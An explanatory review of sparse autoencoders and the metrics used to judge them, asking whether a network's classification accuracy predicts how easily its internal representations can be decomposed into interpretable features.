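# Whether classification accuracy predicts how well sparse autoencoders decompose a neural network's representations

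## Accuracy, internal representations and sparse autoencoders

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers from the list before it. The people who train the network don't choose what these numbers represent, and reading them directly tells a person almost nothing. Interpretability researchers try to make sense of them. One of their most common tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few items from a large learned set. Ideally, each item represents something a person can name, such as a wheel, a negation, or a French word.

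For most networks, researchers also report task accuracy, a much simpler number that gives the share of test items the network gets right on a stated task. Accuracy is easy to measure, and it would be useful if it also predicted which networks an SAE can decompose well.

Suppose two image classifiers each label 80 percent of the same 10,000 test photographs correctly. Someone trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the same layer of each, with the same number of units and the same number of units active per photograph. In the first classifier, one SAE unit switches on for bicycle wheels and another for wet fur, and a person who looks through the photographs that excite a given unit can usually name it within a minute. In the second, a typical unit switches on for some wheels, some lawns and a few lampshades, and the person can't name it. Such pairs may be rare or common. The general question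 is whether accuracy predicts decomposability, meaning how faithfully, sparsely and intelligibly an SAE of fixed size and sparsity can represent a network's internal activations.

### Activations, features and superposition

A layer's activation vector, or its representation of an input, is the list of numbers the layer computes for that input. Each number is the output of one neuron. In a common size of vision model the list has 768 numbers, so each photograph becomes a point in 768-dimensional space.

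A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activation space. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that a feature's strength predict whether the concept is present, and that changing its strength change the network's behaviour accordingly. Most work also assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a feature is a direction in this space. Researchers can then measure how strongly an input shows the feature by projecting the activation vector onto that direction, and can make the network act as if the feature were stronger by adding a bit more of that direction to the vector. Barez and colleagues list counterexamples and treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

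A single neuron can respond to unrelated concepts, which complicates the obvious approach of looking for features in individual neurons. The AI company Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. Researchers would much prefer monosemantic neurons, which respond to only one concept.

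*Superposition* is the best-known explanation of polysemantic neurons, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) is its original statement. A network may represent more features than it has dimensions, in which case their directions can't all be at right angles and must overlap. Take a layer with two neurons and five features to store. The best arrangement spaces the five directions 72 degrees apart, like the spokes of a wheel. If each direction w has length one and each feature i has strength x_i, then projecting the activation h onto the direction of feature i gives

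⟨w_i, h⟩ = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ x_j

The first term is the value being read, and the sum is interference from every other feature present in the same input. With five spokes, a neighbouring feature leaks in at 0.31 of its strength, and a feature on the far side at −0.81. Interference this large would be ruinous if all five features were usually present at once. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, the scheme works when only a few features are active on any one input, so that most collisions never happen, and when the network's task tolerates small errors from those that do. Common features collide more often, so they tend to get directions that overlap less with others, while rare features share.

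Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. Two features can lie at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, so that each neuron responds to both features but the features don't interfere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the feature directions alone. The directions must overlap, and some decoder of a stated kind must still be able to recover each feature to within a stated error. Barez and colleagues call superposition in large language models an unestablished hypothesis.

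In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed the superposition explanation outright. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* recounts how he re-examined a much-cited neuron that fires for foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. He concluded that it detects pointy objects, since it also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes at length passages in which Cammarata blames the apparent muddle on "several ordinary, mostly fixable issues" rather than on superposition. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that making sense of part of what a neuron does is a long way from a guaranteed complete picture. If Cammarata is right, an SAE has less superposition to undo than its inventors supposed. The amount could still differ between networks, which is what matters for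 comparing them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to recover feature directions from activations alone, without feature labels. The TopK SAE described below comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI. Training it requires a large set of activation vectors from one layer of a trained network, which stays frozen.

Call one such vector x, with d entries. The SAE has n units, or latents, and n is usually much larger than d: Gao and colleagues used 32,768 latents for some of their work on GPT-2 small, a language model with 768 entries per vector. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b_pre from x and multiplies the result by a matrix W_enc, which produces one score per latent. Then comes the step that gives the method its name. The SAE keeps the k largest scores, with k perhaps 32, and sets all the others to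 zero:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

Each latent also has a direction of its own in activation space, a column of the decoder matrix W_dec. The decoder multiplies each surviving latent's direction by its score, adds the results together and puts the offset back, which gives the reconstruction x̂:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The training loss is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, ‖x − x̂‖². Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to reduce this distance over millions or billions of vectors, without using labels. Since the SAE can use only k latents for each input, it achieves the lowest loss by learning directions that recur across many inputs, and those directions are the candidate features.

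The five-spoked wheel shows why this can undo superposition. If an SAE has five latents whose encoder and decoder directions match the five features, and only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the latents score 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. With k = 1, the SAE keeps the first score, discards the leakage and rebuilds the activation exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1 and k = 2, the SAE selects the right two latents, but each scores 1.31 instead of 1 because it also responds to the neighbouring feature. The SAE therefore identifies the correct features but overstates their strengths. A space of 768 dimensions has far more room for nearly perpendicular directions, so the errors can be much smaller.

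Many SAEs use an older design. Their encoder applies a ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero, and their loss adds a penalty on the L1 norm, the sum of the latent values: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The L1 norm substitutes for the number of active latents (the L0), which changes in jumps and so gives training no useful gradient. But the L1 penalty also makes every active latent too weak. If a single latent should have the value a, the loss (a − z)² + λz is smallest at z = a − λ/2. Gao and colleagues call this shrinkage, and TopK avoids it. With L1, a researcher also has to tune λ to get the desired L0, whereas TopK fixes it in advance. TopK therefore makes it much easier to hold sparsity equal when comparing two networks.

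Sparsity also makes it possible for individual latents to be meaningful. Without it, Zhao explains, a researcher could rotate the whole set of latents and get an equally good reconstruction, with no reason to prefer one set of directions to another. If most inputs use only a few latents, almost any rotation destroys that sparsity, so the data favor particular directions. But sparsity only weakly guarantees that the latents are meaningful. No SAE can separate two properties that always occur together. Gao and colleagues also point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by scattering latents densely over the whole space, without revealing any structure. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe it as a basic premise of the method that good, sparse reconstruction makes the learned directions align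 with the network's own features. No term in the loss enforces this alignment. Zhao calls what an SAE produces a "feature proposal", which someone then has to test.

### What accuracy leaves open

Classification accuracy is the share of test items a model labels correctly. Barez and colleagues call this kind of evaluation behavioural because it treats the model as a black box. A layer affects accuracy only through its effect on the model's answers.

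Classification accuracy only weakly constrains a network's internal representations. A classifier with ten classes, for example, computes ten weighted sums of the final layer's activations and picks the class with the largest. If that layer has 768 neurons, activations can vary along at least 758 dimensions without changing any of the sums, and therefore without changing the answer. One network might represent background and lighting separately in those dimensions, while another might mix them in a way that is hard to interpret. An SAE has to reconstruct these dimensions too, because its loss covers the whole activation vector. Earlier layers have still more freedom, since later layers can compensate for how an earlier one arranges its information. Rescaling some neurons can also change how well an SAE appears to perform, even when the next layer reverses the rescaling and every answer stays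 the same.

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a frozen network's activations, often to test a foundation model (a large general-purpose model trained without the labels of the task at hand). Probe accuracy depends on the layer, so it seems more relevant to sparse autoencoders than the network's own accuracy. But a ten-class probe computes only ten weighted sums of the activations, so a high score shows that information about those ten classes is easy to read from the layer and doesn't measure what else the layer represents.

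So accuracy doesn't logically determine how well a sparse autoencoder can decompose a network's representations. If the two are correlated, it must be because the training that makes a network accurate also tends to arrange its layers in a particular way. There are decent theoretical reasons to expect such a tendency, but some suggest that this training makes representations easier to decompose, and others that it makes them harder.

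### Why a better model might be easier to decompose

Data have underlying causes, such as the object, pose and light source that determine how a photograph looks, and a network that predicts well may have to recover something like those causes. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul et al., 2024) formalizes this intuition as a theorem about ordinary classifiers. The theorem assumes that each input comes from a vector of hidden factors, also called z but unrelated to the SAE's latents. It also assumes that each class c has a central vector v_c, that the factors of the class's members scatter around v_c, and that different factors always produce different inputs.

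Under these assumptions, if classes are equally common, the true log-odds of class c against class c′ is κ⟨v_c − v_c′, z⟩, where κ measures how tightly members of a class cluster. This is a linear function of the hidden factors z. The classifier's own log-odds, up to a scaling constant, is ⟨w_c − w_c′, f(x)⟩, a linear function of its last-layer representation f(x), with one weight vector w_c per class. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, reaches its minimum when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so at the minimum the two expressions agree for every pair of classes. With enough classes pointing in enough different directions, f(x) must then equal the hidden factors up to a linear transformation, even though the labels don't include those factors.

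Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, reach a similar result for language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Here the hidden causes are discrete concepts that generate both the text so far and the next token. If the text nearly determines the concepts, and the tokens are varied enough, the representation is approximately a linear transformation of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the text. One might therefore expect a model that predicts better to come closer to the ideal case and have more readable directions.

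That step is an extrapolation with several gaps. The theorems describe a model at the exact minimum of its loss, with unlimited data. Accuracy depends only on which class the model ranks first, not on the probabilities it assigns, so two classifiers at 80 percent accuracy may be at quite different distances from that minimum. A linear transformation can also make the representation harder for an SAE to decompose. A linear probe can undo the transformation if no information is lost, but the transformation can squeeze two directions until they nearly coincide, and an SAE then struggles to tell them apart. Finally, Reizinger and colleagues' assumptions don't imply that the hidden factors are sparse, and SAEs rely on sparsity.

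### Why a better model might be harder to decompose

The opposite expectation is that higher accuracy is partly a sign of denser packing, because a network of fixed width can improve by storing more features and tolerating some interference between them. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) points out that a language model has to handle more than fifty thousand tokens, and many more abstract concepts, in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. In the simplified model studied there, a network without superposition represents the most frequent features perfectly and ignores the others. Ignoring a feature lowers accuracy on test items that depend on it.

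Denser packing makes a network's representations harder for an SAE of fixed size to decompose. Telling 120 breeds of dog apart takes many more features than telling dogs from cats, and once a network has more features than the SAE has latents, some features must share a latent or go missing from the reconstruction. Before training an SAE on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues similarly expected that a model with such broad capabilities would need a very large number of latents. But better models are often wider as well, and extra width lowers the density. The difficulty depends on the number of features per dimension, which accuracy doesn't measure.

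The two expectations conflict less than they appear to. In Liu and colleagues' theorem, the matrix that maps concepts to the representation has a row for each dimension of the representation and a column for each possible combination of concept values. Twenty yes-or-no concepts make more than a million combinations, so the matrix has far more columns than rows, and its columns must overlap. A language model could therefore represent every concept where the theorem predicts and still give an SAE a crowded space to decompose. The theory does not yet establish which effect dominates as models improve. Zhao lists as an open problem the closely related question of whether larger models become more interpretable because their features specialise, or less so because the computation spreads over more parts.

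## How the quality of a decomposition is measured

Theory doesn't settle whether accurate networks are easier to decompose, so researchers need experiments and a way to measure decomposability. The ideal measure would be the share of a network's features that the SAE found, but nobody has a list of the features a real network uses. Researchers instead compare the SAE's reconstruction with the original activations, count active or inactive latents, or estimate how easily a person could name each latent. Most papers use these measures to rank several SAEs trained on one network. Ranking two networks is harder, because their scores can differ for reasons unrelated to how well the SAE separated their features.

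### Squared error and explained variance

The most direct measure is the mean squared error (MSE) of the reconstruction, which is also the main term in the SAE's training loss. For N activation vectors x_n with reconstructions x̂_n, it is

MSE = (1/N) Σ_n ‖x_n − x̂_n‖²

If every activation in a layer grows tenfold, this error grows a hundredfold. Explained variance removes that dependence by comparing the error with the spread of the activations around their mean x̄:

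EV = 1 − Σ_n ‖x_n − x̂_n‖² / Σ_n ‖x_n − x̄‖²

Explained variance is 0 for an SAE that always outputs the mean activation and 1 for an SAE that reconstructs every activation perfectly. Papers on vision models often call it R².

Rescaling a whole layer doesn't change explained variance, but rescaling some directions more than others can. A network with two inputs shows this. Let x_1 and x_2 be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the correct label be the sign of x_2. Model A's layer holds (x_1, x_2), and its readout outputs the sign of the second entry. Model B's layer holds (10·x_1, 0.1·x_2), and its readout multiplies the second entry by 10 before taking the sign. Both models classify every input correctly.

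Now give each model an SAE that captures x_1 and nothing else, so that it rebuilds the second entry as 0 every time.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the layer | 1 + 1 = 2 | 100 + 0.01 = 100.01 |
| Squared error of the SAE | 1 | 0.01 |
| Explained variance | 1 − 1/2 = 50% | 1 − 0.01/100.01 = 99.99% |
| Accuracy of the model | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with the reconstruction spliced in | 50% | 50% |

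Splicing in means replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and running the rest of the model as usual. Both models then guess at random, because the SAE has discarded x_2, the only input that determines the answer. So two equally accurate models can get very different decomposition scores, and here the SAE with the higher score preserves the model's answers no better than the other. An SAE that captured only x_2 would preserve every answer in both models, yet it would explain 50 percent of the variance in A and 0.01 percent in B.

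The difference in scale also affects what an SAE learns. An SAE with a single latent, trained on model B, would learn the x_1 direction, which has 10,000 times the variance of x_2. Training on model A would favor neither direction, since any direction explains half the variance.

Normalisation fixes part of this. Dividing each neuron by its standard deviation makes the two layers identical, so the SAE that captures x_1 explains 50 percent of the variance in both. Dividing the whole vector by its average length doesn't help, because x_1 would still be 100 times larger than x_2 in model B. If the stretched direction runs diagonally across several neurons, rescaling neurons one at a time won't undo the stretch. That takes whitening, which finds the directions along which the activations vary independently and rescales each to variance 1. But whitening also inflates directions that hold little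 but noise, and the SAE may then use latents to represent them. Even after normalisation, an SAE that keeps x_1 and an SAE that keeps x_2 both score 50 percent, although only one of them preserves the model's answers.

### Loss recovered

Loss recovered puts the splicing test on a scale. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs trained on language models, define it as

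(H* − H_0) / (H_orig − H_0)

where H_orig is the model's ordinary loss, H* is its loss with the SAE's reconstruction spliced in, and H_0 is its loss when the researcher sets the layer's activations to zero. For an image classifier, the loss on the labels can play the same part. In the two-input example, an SAE that captures only x_1 scores exactly 0 on both models, since the readout receives 0 either way and H* equals H_0. An SAE that captures only x_2 scores 1 on both, although it loses nearly all of model B's variance.

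That makes loss recovered the better guide to whether an SAE keeps what the model uses. But it doesn't measure whether the SAE keeps anything else in the layer, including information the model would need on a different task. It also depends heavily on H_0. Suppose two language models each have a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.9 with the reconstruction in place. If zeroing the layer raises the loss to 12 in one model and to 6 in the other, loss recovered is 90 percent in the first and 70 percent in the second, even though the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.9 in both. Anyone comparing models should also report the raw increase in loss.

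Karvonen and colleagues regard the trade-off between sparsity and faithful reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE. They trained more than 200 SAEs, including Matryoshka SAEs, which sort their latents into nested groups and require the smaller groups to reconstruct the activations on their own. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than TopK SAEs on this trade-off but much better on tests of whether the latents keep concepts separate.

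### Sparsity, and what happens when it is set wrongly

L0 is the average number of latents active per input:

L0 = (1/N) Σ_n (number of latents i with z_i(x_n) ≠ 0)

In a TopK SAE, L0 equals k, or slightly less if some of the k largest scores are negative and the SAE discards them. Many papers plot reconstruction error against L0 and treat the SAE with the lowest error at a given L0 as the best. This assumes that any reasonably low L0 is as valid as any other.

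Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested that assumption with artificial activations built from features they chose themselves. Their smallest case had five features, with two active on average, and one of the five tended to appear together with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then lowered the L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution. Training moved the SAE away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each absorbed some of the feature they tended to appear with. When the L0 is too low for that feature to have its own latent, mixing a little of it into the other latents lowers the error on average. When features tended not to appear together, the latents absorbed a negative amount instead. They suggest that in a real model, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of a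 Harry Potter feature.

In a larger case, with 50 features and an average of 11 active, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared two SAEs at an L0 of 5. The trained SAE, whose latents mixed features, had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Ranking the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore have favored the wrong one. They also prove that below the true L0 the correct SAE isn't a local minimum of the expected error, so longer training won't help.

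The artificial features in these experiments were at right angles to one another, so the experiments leave out the interference that superposition would add. But tests on two language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, suggested a similar problem. The tests measured how much the latents' directions overlap on average, which should rise when latents share pieces of the same features. The overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and the latents were most useful for detecting labelled concepts at about the same L0. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. The overlap curve can be nearly flat over a wide range, so it is better for ruling out an L0 that is too low than for finding the best one.

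The choice of k matters a lot when comparing networks, because two networks may not have the same number of features active per input. With k = 32 for both, one SAE may be close to its network's number of active features while the other is far below it and has many latents that mix features. Reconstruction error may not reveal this, because the SAE keeps the error down by mixing features.

### Dead latents and activation outliers

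A dead latent never activates on the inputs that a researcher checks. The dead fraction is the share of latents i with z_i(x_n) = 0 for all N inputs. It depends somewhat on N, because a latent for a very rare feature can look dead in a small sample. If 70 percent of an SAE's 32,000 latents are dead, only 9,600 are in use, and its scores are those of a much smaller SAE than the researcher meant to train.

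Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on many different networks. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72 percent died on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. They traced the difference to neurons whose output is large and nearly the same for every input. Before the SAE selects its active latents, latent i scores

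w_i · x = w_i · μ + w_i · (x − μ)

where w_i is its encoder direction and μ is the average activation. The first term is the same for every input and the second carries the information. Suppose one neuron always outputs about 1,000 while the others vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A latent that happens to start training with a weight of −0.01 on that neuron gets −10 on every input, and nothing in the other neurons is likely to outweigh it. The latent never activates, so it receives no gradient and can't learn its way out. A latent that starts at +0.01 gets +10 and activates on everything.

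Simon and colleagues summarise the problem in one ratio, γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, the size of the average activation relative to the size of its variation. For an untrained SAE, they derive the share of latents whose scores stay negative on every input:

P(dead) = Φ(−C/γ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C is about 4.26 when the researcher checks 100,000 inputs. At γ = 1, the formula gives about one dead latent in 100,000. At γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, it gives 39 percent. TopK leaves many more latents dead, because a latent can have positive scores and still never rank among the top k. With 8,192 latents and k = 64, the share of dead latents approaches 99.2 percent as γ grows. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the share of latents dead under TopK at the start of training was 0.89.

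Training can revive dead latents, but those whose scores are always negative recover only as training moves the SAE's offset toward the average activation, which is slow when that average is large. On artificial activations with γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90 percent of latents were still dead after two million training steps. Mean-centring avoids this delay by setting the offset to the centre of the activations before training starts. On AlphaFold3, it cut the initial dead fraction from 98 percent to under 5 percent. On the protein model ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred SAE with four times as many latents captured 73.

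Without centring, a researcher could easily have concluded that ESM3 is a poorly organised network. The same is true of DINOv3, an image model, where SAE latents were hardly monosemantic without centring and noticeably more so with it. Centring removes a constant offset, which carries no information about the input and needn't affect accuracy, because the next layer can subtract it. Centring wasn't enough for Evo1, a genomic model in which 4 of 4,096 directions hold 99 percent of the variance. About 58 percent of SAE latents stayed dead after training with centring, but whitening removed that problem. The share of dead latents also varied from 20 to 80 percent between layers of ESM3 alone, so the choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of network.

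### Automated interpretability scores

None of the measures so far tests whether a latent means anything to a person. Researchers usually test this with language models. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, showed Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, 40 text samples that activate a latent and asked for a short explanation. They then gave the model that explanation, 100 new samples that activate the latent and 100 that don't, and asked it to tell them apart. The detection score is the share it gets right, so 0.5 is chance. An alternative called fuzzing highlights a word and asks the model whether the latent is active there. For two SAEs with 32,000 latents each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, the average score was 0.72.

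A high score means that someone can describe when the latent activates. It doesn't mean that the network uses the latent, or that the SAE as a whole captures much of the layer. Latents from SAEs trained on random networks can have plausible explanations too. Researchers can also ask people, instead of a language model, to click on or describe what a unit responds to, but that is slow and expensive.

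The scores also depend on details that papers often leave out. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the text corpus, the random draw of samples, the model that writes the explanations and the wording of the prompt. Together these choices caused more variation in the scores than the design of the SAE did, for all four scoring methods and both language models. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when latents keep their relative scores after a change in procedure and near 0 when they don't. Values below 0.5 are conventionally considered poor. For detection, the most stable of the four methods, the correlation on Pythia 160M was 0.15 after a change of corpus and 0.18 after a fresh draw of samples. It was higher, at 0.75, after a change of the model that writes the explanations.

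The average score over many latents can stay steady even when individual scores change. So it may be reasonable to compare two networks by their average scores if one team scores both with the same procedure. Comparing averages from different papers is much riskier.

### The MonoSemanticity Score

For vision models, a popular alternative uses image similarity instead of explanations. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the MonoSemanticity Score (MS), which asks whether the images that activate a latent resemble one another. The calculation starts with a set of images and a separate pretrained image model, the encoder E, which turns each image into a vector. For every pair of images n and m, the cosine of the angle between their vectors gives a similarity s_nm. The latent's activation on each image, rescaled to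 run from 0 to 1, gives a weight a_n. The score is the average similarity over all pairs, weighted by how strongly both images activate the latent:

MS = Σ_{n≠m} a_n a_m s_nm / Σ_{n≠m} a_n a_m

(The formula in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. But a latent that is silent on most images could then never score near 1, and the paper reports scores of 1.00, so the weighted average must be what Pach and colleagues computed.)

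To check the score against human judgement, researchers showed people two sets of images, each containing the 16 images that most activate one unit, and asked which set was more focused on a single thing. Over 1,000 such questions, people's choices matched the MS ranking 79 percent of the time. Agreement was 56 percent when the two scores were within 0.1 of each other and 94 percent when they differed by 0.8 or more. MS can therefore be used to distinguish a clear latent from a muddled one, but small differences in the score mean little.

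MS also changes with sparsity. For SAEs on the last layer of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, average MS fell from 0.37 at k = 1 to 0.07 at k = 50, while explained variance rose from 31 to 75 percent. If two networks are compared at different sparsity levels, either one could have the higher MS.

The larger problem for comparing networks is the choice of encoder. A neuron that responds about equally to everything should score about the average similarity between two random images, and that average varies widely between encoders. Pach and colleagues found that CLIP's raw neurons, without an SAE, had an average MS of 0.0135 when the similarities came from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels or captions, and 0.48 when they came from a smaller version of CLIP. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński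 (2026) measured the average similarity directly and got 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another model of images and text), and 0.07 for DINOv3. When they used each network as the encoder for its own SAE, CLIP had the highest MS in every configuration they tried.

Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same problem with video. They trained SAEs with 6,144 latents and k = 64 on the final layers of DINOv2 and of VideoMAE, a model trained on video. With similarities computed from each model's own activations, VideoMAE's SAEs scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's scored between 0.32 and 0.37. When they recomputed the scores with CLIP as the encoder for both models, VideoMAE's apparent advantage disappeared, and every SAE scored 0.67 or 0.68.

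If VideoMAE gives nearly parallel vectors to all clips, any latent would score close to 1 in VideoMAE's own space, which would explain the gap. The equal scores under CLIP don't prove that the two models are equally interpretable, though, because CLIP's floor of around 0.5 leaves less room for real differences to show up, and an image encoder may well miss similarities of movement. Dokme and Vishwanath don't claim that CLIP is neutral. They conclude that MS in a model's own space can be used to compare SAEs on that model, but not to compare models.

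Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that doesn't need an encoder. For each image, they list the active latents, meaning those above their average activation in training. A latent's score is the average overlap between the lists of pairs of images that both activate it, measured as the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The gaps between CLIP, BLIP2 and DINOv3 were much smaller under this score. Its weakness is that an SAE full of redundant latents that always fire together would score well.

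### Agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which a number called the seed determines. If an SAE really recovers a network's features, a second run with a different seed should find the same ones. The simplest measure of agreement takes each latent's decoder direction d_i in one SAE, finds the most similar direction d′_j in the other, and averages over the n latents:

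MMCS = (1/n) Σ_i max_j cos(d_i, d′_j)

MMCS stands for mean maximum cosine similarity. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also reports the share of latents whose best match has a cosine similarity above 0.7, which is easier to interpret. Paulo and Belrose use a stricter test. They pair the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions, and count a feature as shared only if both pairings agree and both similarities exceed 0.7. By this test, two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M shared 42 percent of their features, and SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent.

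These figures depend on the SAE as well as the network. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, agreement fell with more latents and with a larger k, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in another run about 75 percent of the time on average, though they used a looser criterion and smaller SAEs than Paulo and Belrose.

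Disagreement between runs isn't always a failure, because the network's features in a region of activation space may have no unique set of directions for an SAE to find. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most latents reappear nearly always or hardly ever. Removing the unstable ones barely changed the explained variance or the model's loss, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. As a group, though, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, and each run divided that region differently.

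A similarity score also needs a baseline, because the best match among thousands of random directions is closer than one might expect. The baseline rises with the number of latents and falls with the width of the layer. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Bright Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that had learned arithmetic. Reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (20 passes through the data), but the similarity score kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the random baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also reports SAEs whose reconstruction appeared to have converged, but whose directions scored within 1.5 percent of the random baseline. A researcher who stops training when the error flattens may therefore be scoring directions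 that are still close to arbitrary.

### An audit of the benchmarks

Most tests of SAEs use SAEBench, so its reliability matters for nearly all SAE research. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its tests. He first ran each test five times, with different seeds, on one fixed SAE for Gemma-2-2b, so all the variation in scores was noise. From the standard deviation s of that noise, he calculated that two single-run scores must differ by about 3.93 s before a researcher can trust the difference.

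| Test | What the tester does | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | Predicts labelled concepts from a few latents, on 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | Has a language model explain latents and predict when they activate | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | Predicts labelled concepts from one latent, on 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
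| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | Switches off latents to remove a bias from a classifier | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | Switches off latents for one class and checks that others survive | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The smallest difference that targeted probe perturbation can reliably detect is nearly as large as the score itself. That test and spurious correlation removal also had other problems. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as the SAE trained, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with 16,384 known features and compared them with a perfect SAE built from those features. On spurious correlation removal at its standard setting, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35. He recommends dropping both tests. Sparse probing tracked true quality reasonably well, with a rank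 correlation of 0.70 when the probe used one latent to detect a single feature that the SAE had room for.

The other tests were usable but coarse. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. Only seven of the 34 scores he examined differed reliably between the versions, and four of those seven were basic reconstruction measures. Squared error separated SAEs more cleanly than any of the interpretability tests. But in *Sparse but Wrong*, squared error clearly favored the wrong SAE, so a measure that separates SAEs well may still rank them incorrectly.

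Chanin's audit compared SAEs trained on the same network, and his tests of whether scores can distinguish between SAEs all used Gemma-2-2b. The audit doesn't show how the scores behave across networks, where differences in scale, outliers and natural sparsity affect them in addition to noise. It also couldn't check automated interpretability against known features, because artificial activations have no text for a language model to explain.

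### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A researcher comparing how easily two equally accurate image classifiers can be decomposed should collect activations from the same photographs and from comparable layers, ideally several in each classifier, because ESM3 varied so much between layers. Both sets of activations need the same centring and normalisation. Reporting γ and the number of dead latents shows whether the SAEs ended up the same effective size.

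Choosing the SAE size is harder if one network is wider than the other. Giving both SAEs the same number of latents leaves the wider network with fewer latents per dimension. Giving both the same ratio of latents to dimensions leaves the wider network with a larger SAE, which tends to explain more variance and be less consistent between seeds. Neither choice is neutral, so a careful study would try both and check whether the networks rank the same way.

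Comparing two networks at a single shared k isn't enough, because that k may suit one network better than the other. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training SAEs across a range of L0 (the average number of active latents per input) from 20 to 200 and comparing whole curves. If one network is ahead at every L0, the result doesn't depend on which L0 is chosen. If the curves cross, which network is more decomposable depends on how many latents per input a person is willing to read.

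Scoring should use the same images or text, the same explainer and prompts, and the same encoder for both networks, and the encoder should be neither of the networks under comparison. A second encoder is an easy check on the first. Each similarity score should come with a baseline, the score that random directions or unselective neurons would get. Each SAE should be trained with several seeds, for long enough that agreement between seeds levels off, because a gap between two networks means little if it is no larger than the gap between two runs on the same network.

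## Six vision transformers judged by people

Automated interpretability scores use a language model or an image encoder in place of a person, and the scores can change depending on which model is used. Some researchers test people instead. They show a participant what one unit of a network responds to, then check whether the participant can predict how that unit will respond to a new image. Running the same test on several networks gives each a human score to compare with its classification accuracy.

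### Choosing between two images

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran such a test on about 84 units from each of nine image models. The units were the networks' own neurons and channels, not SAE latents. A participant saw nine images that excited a unit strongly and nine that barely excited it, then chose which of two new images would excite it more. Random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

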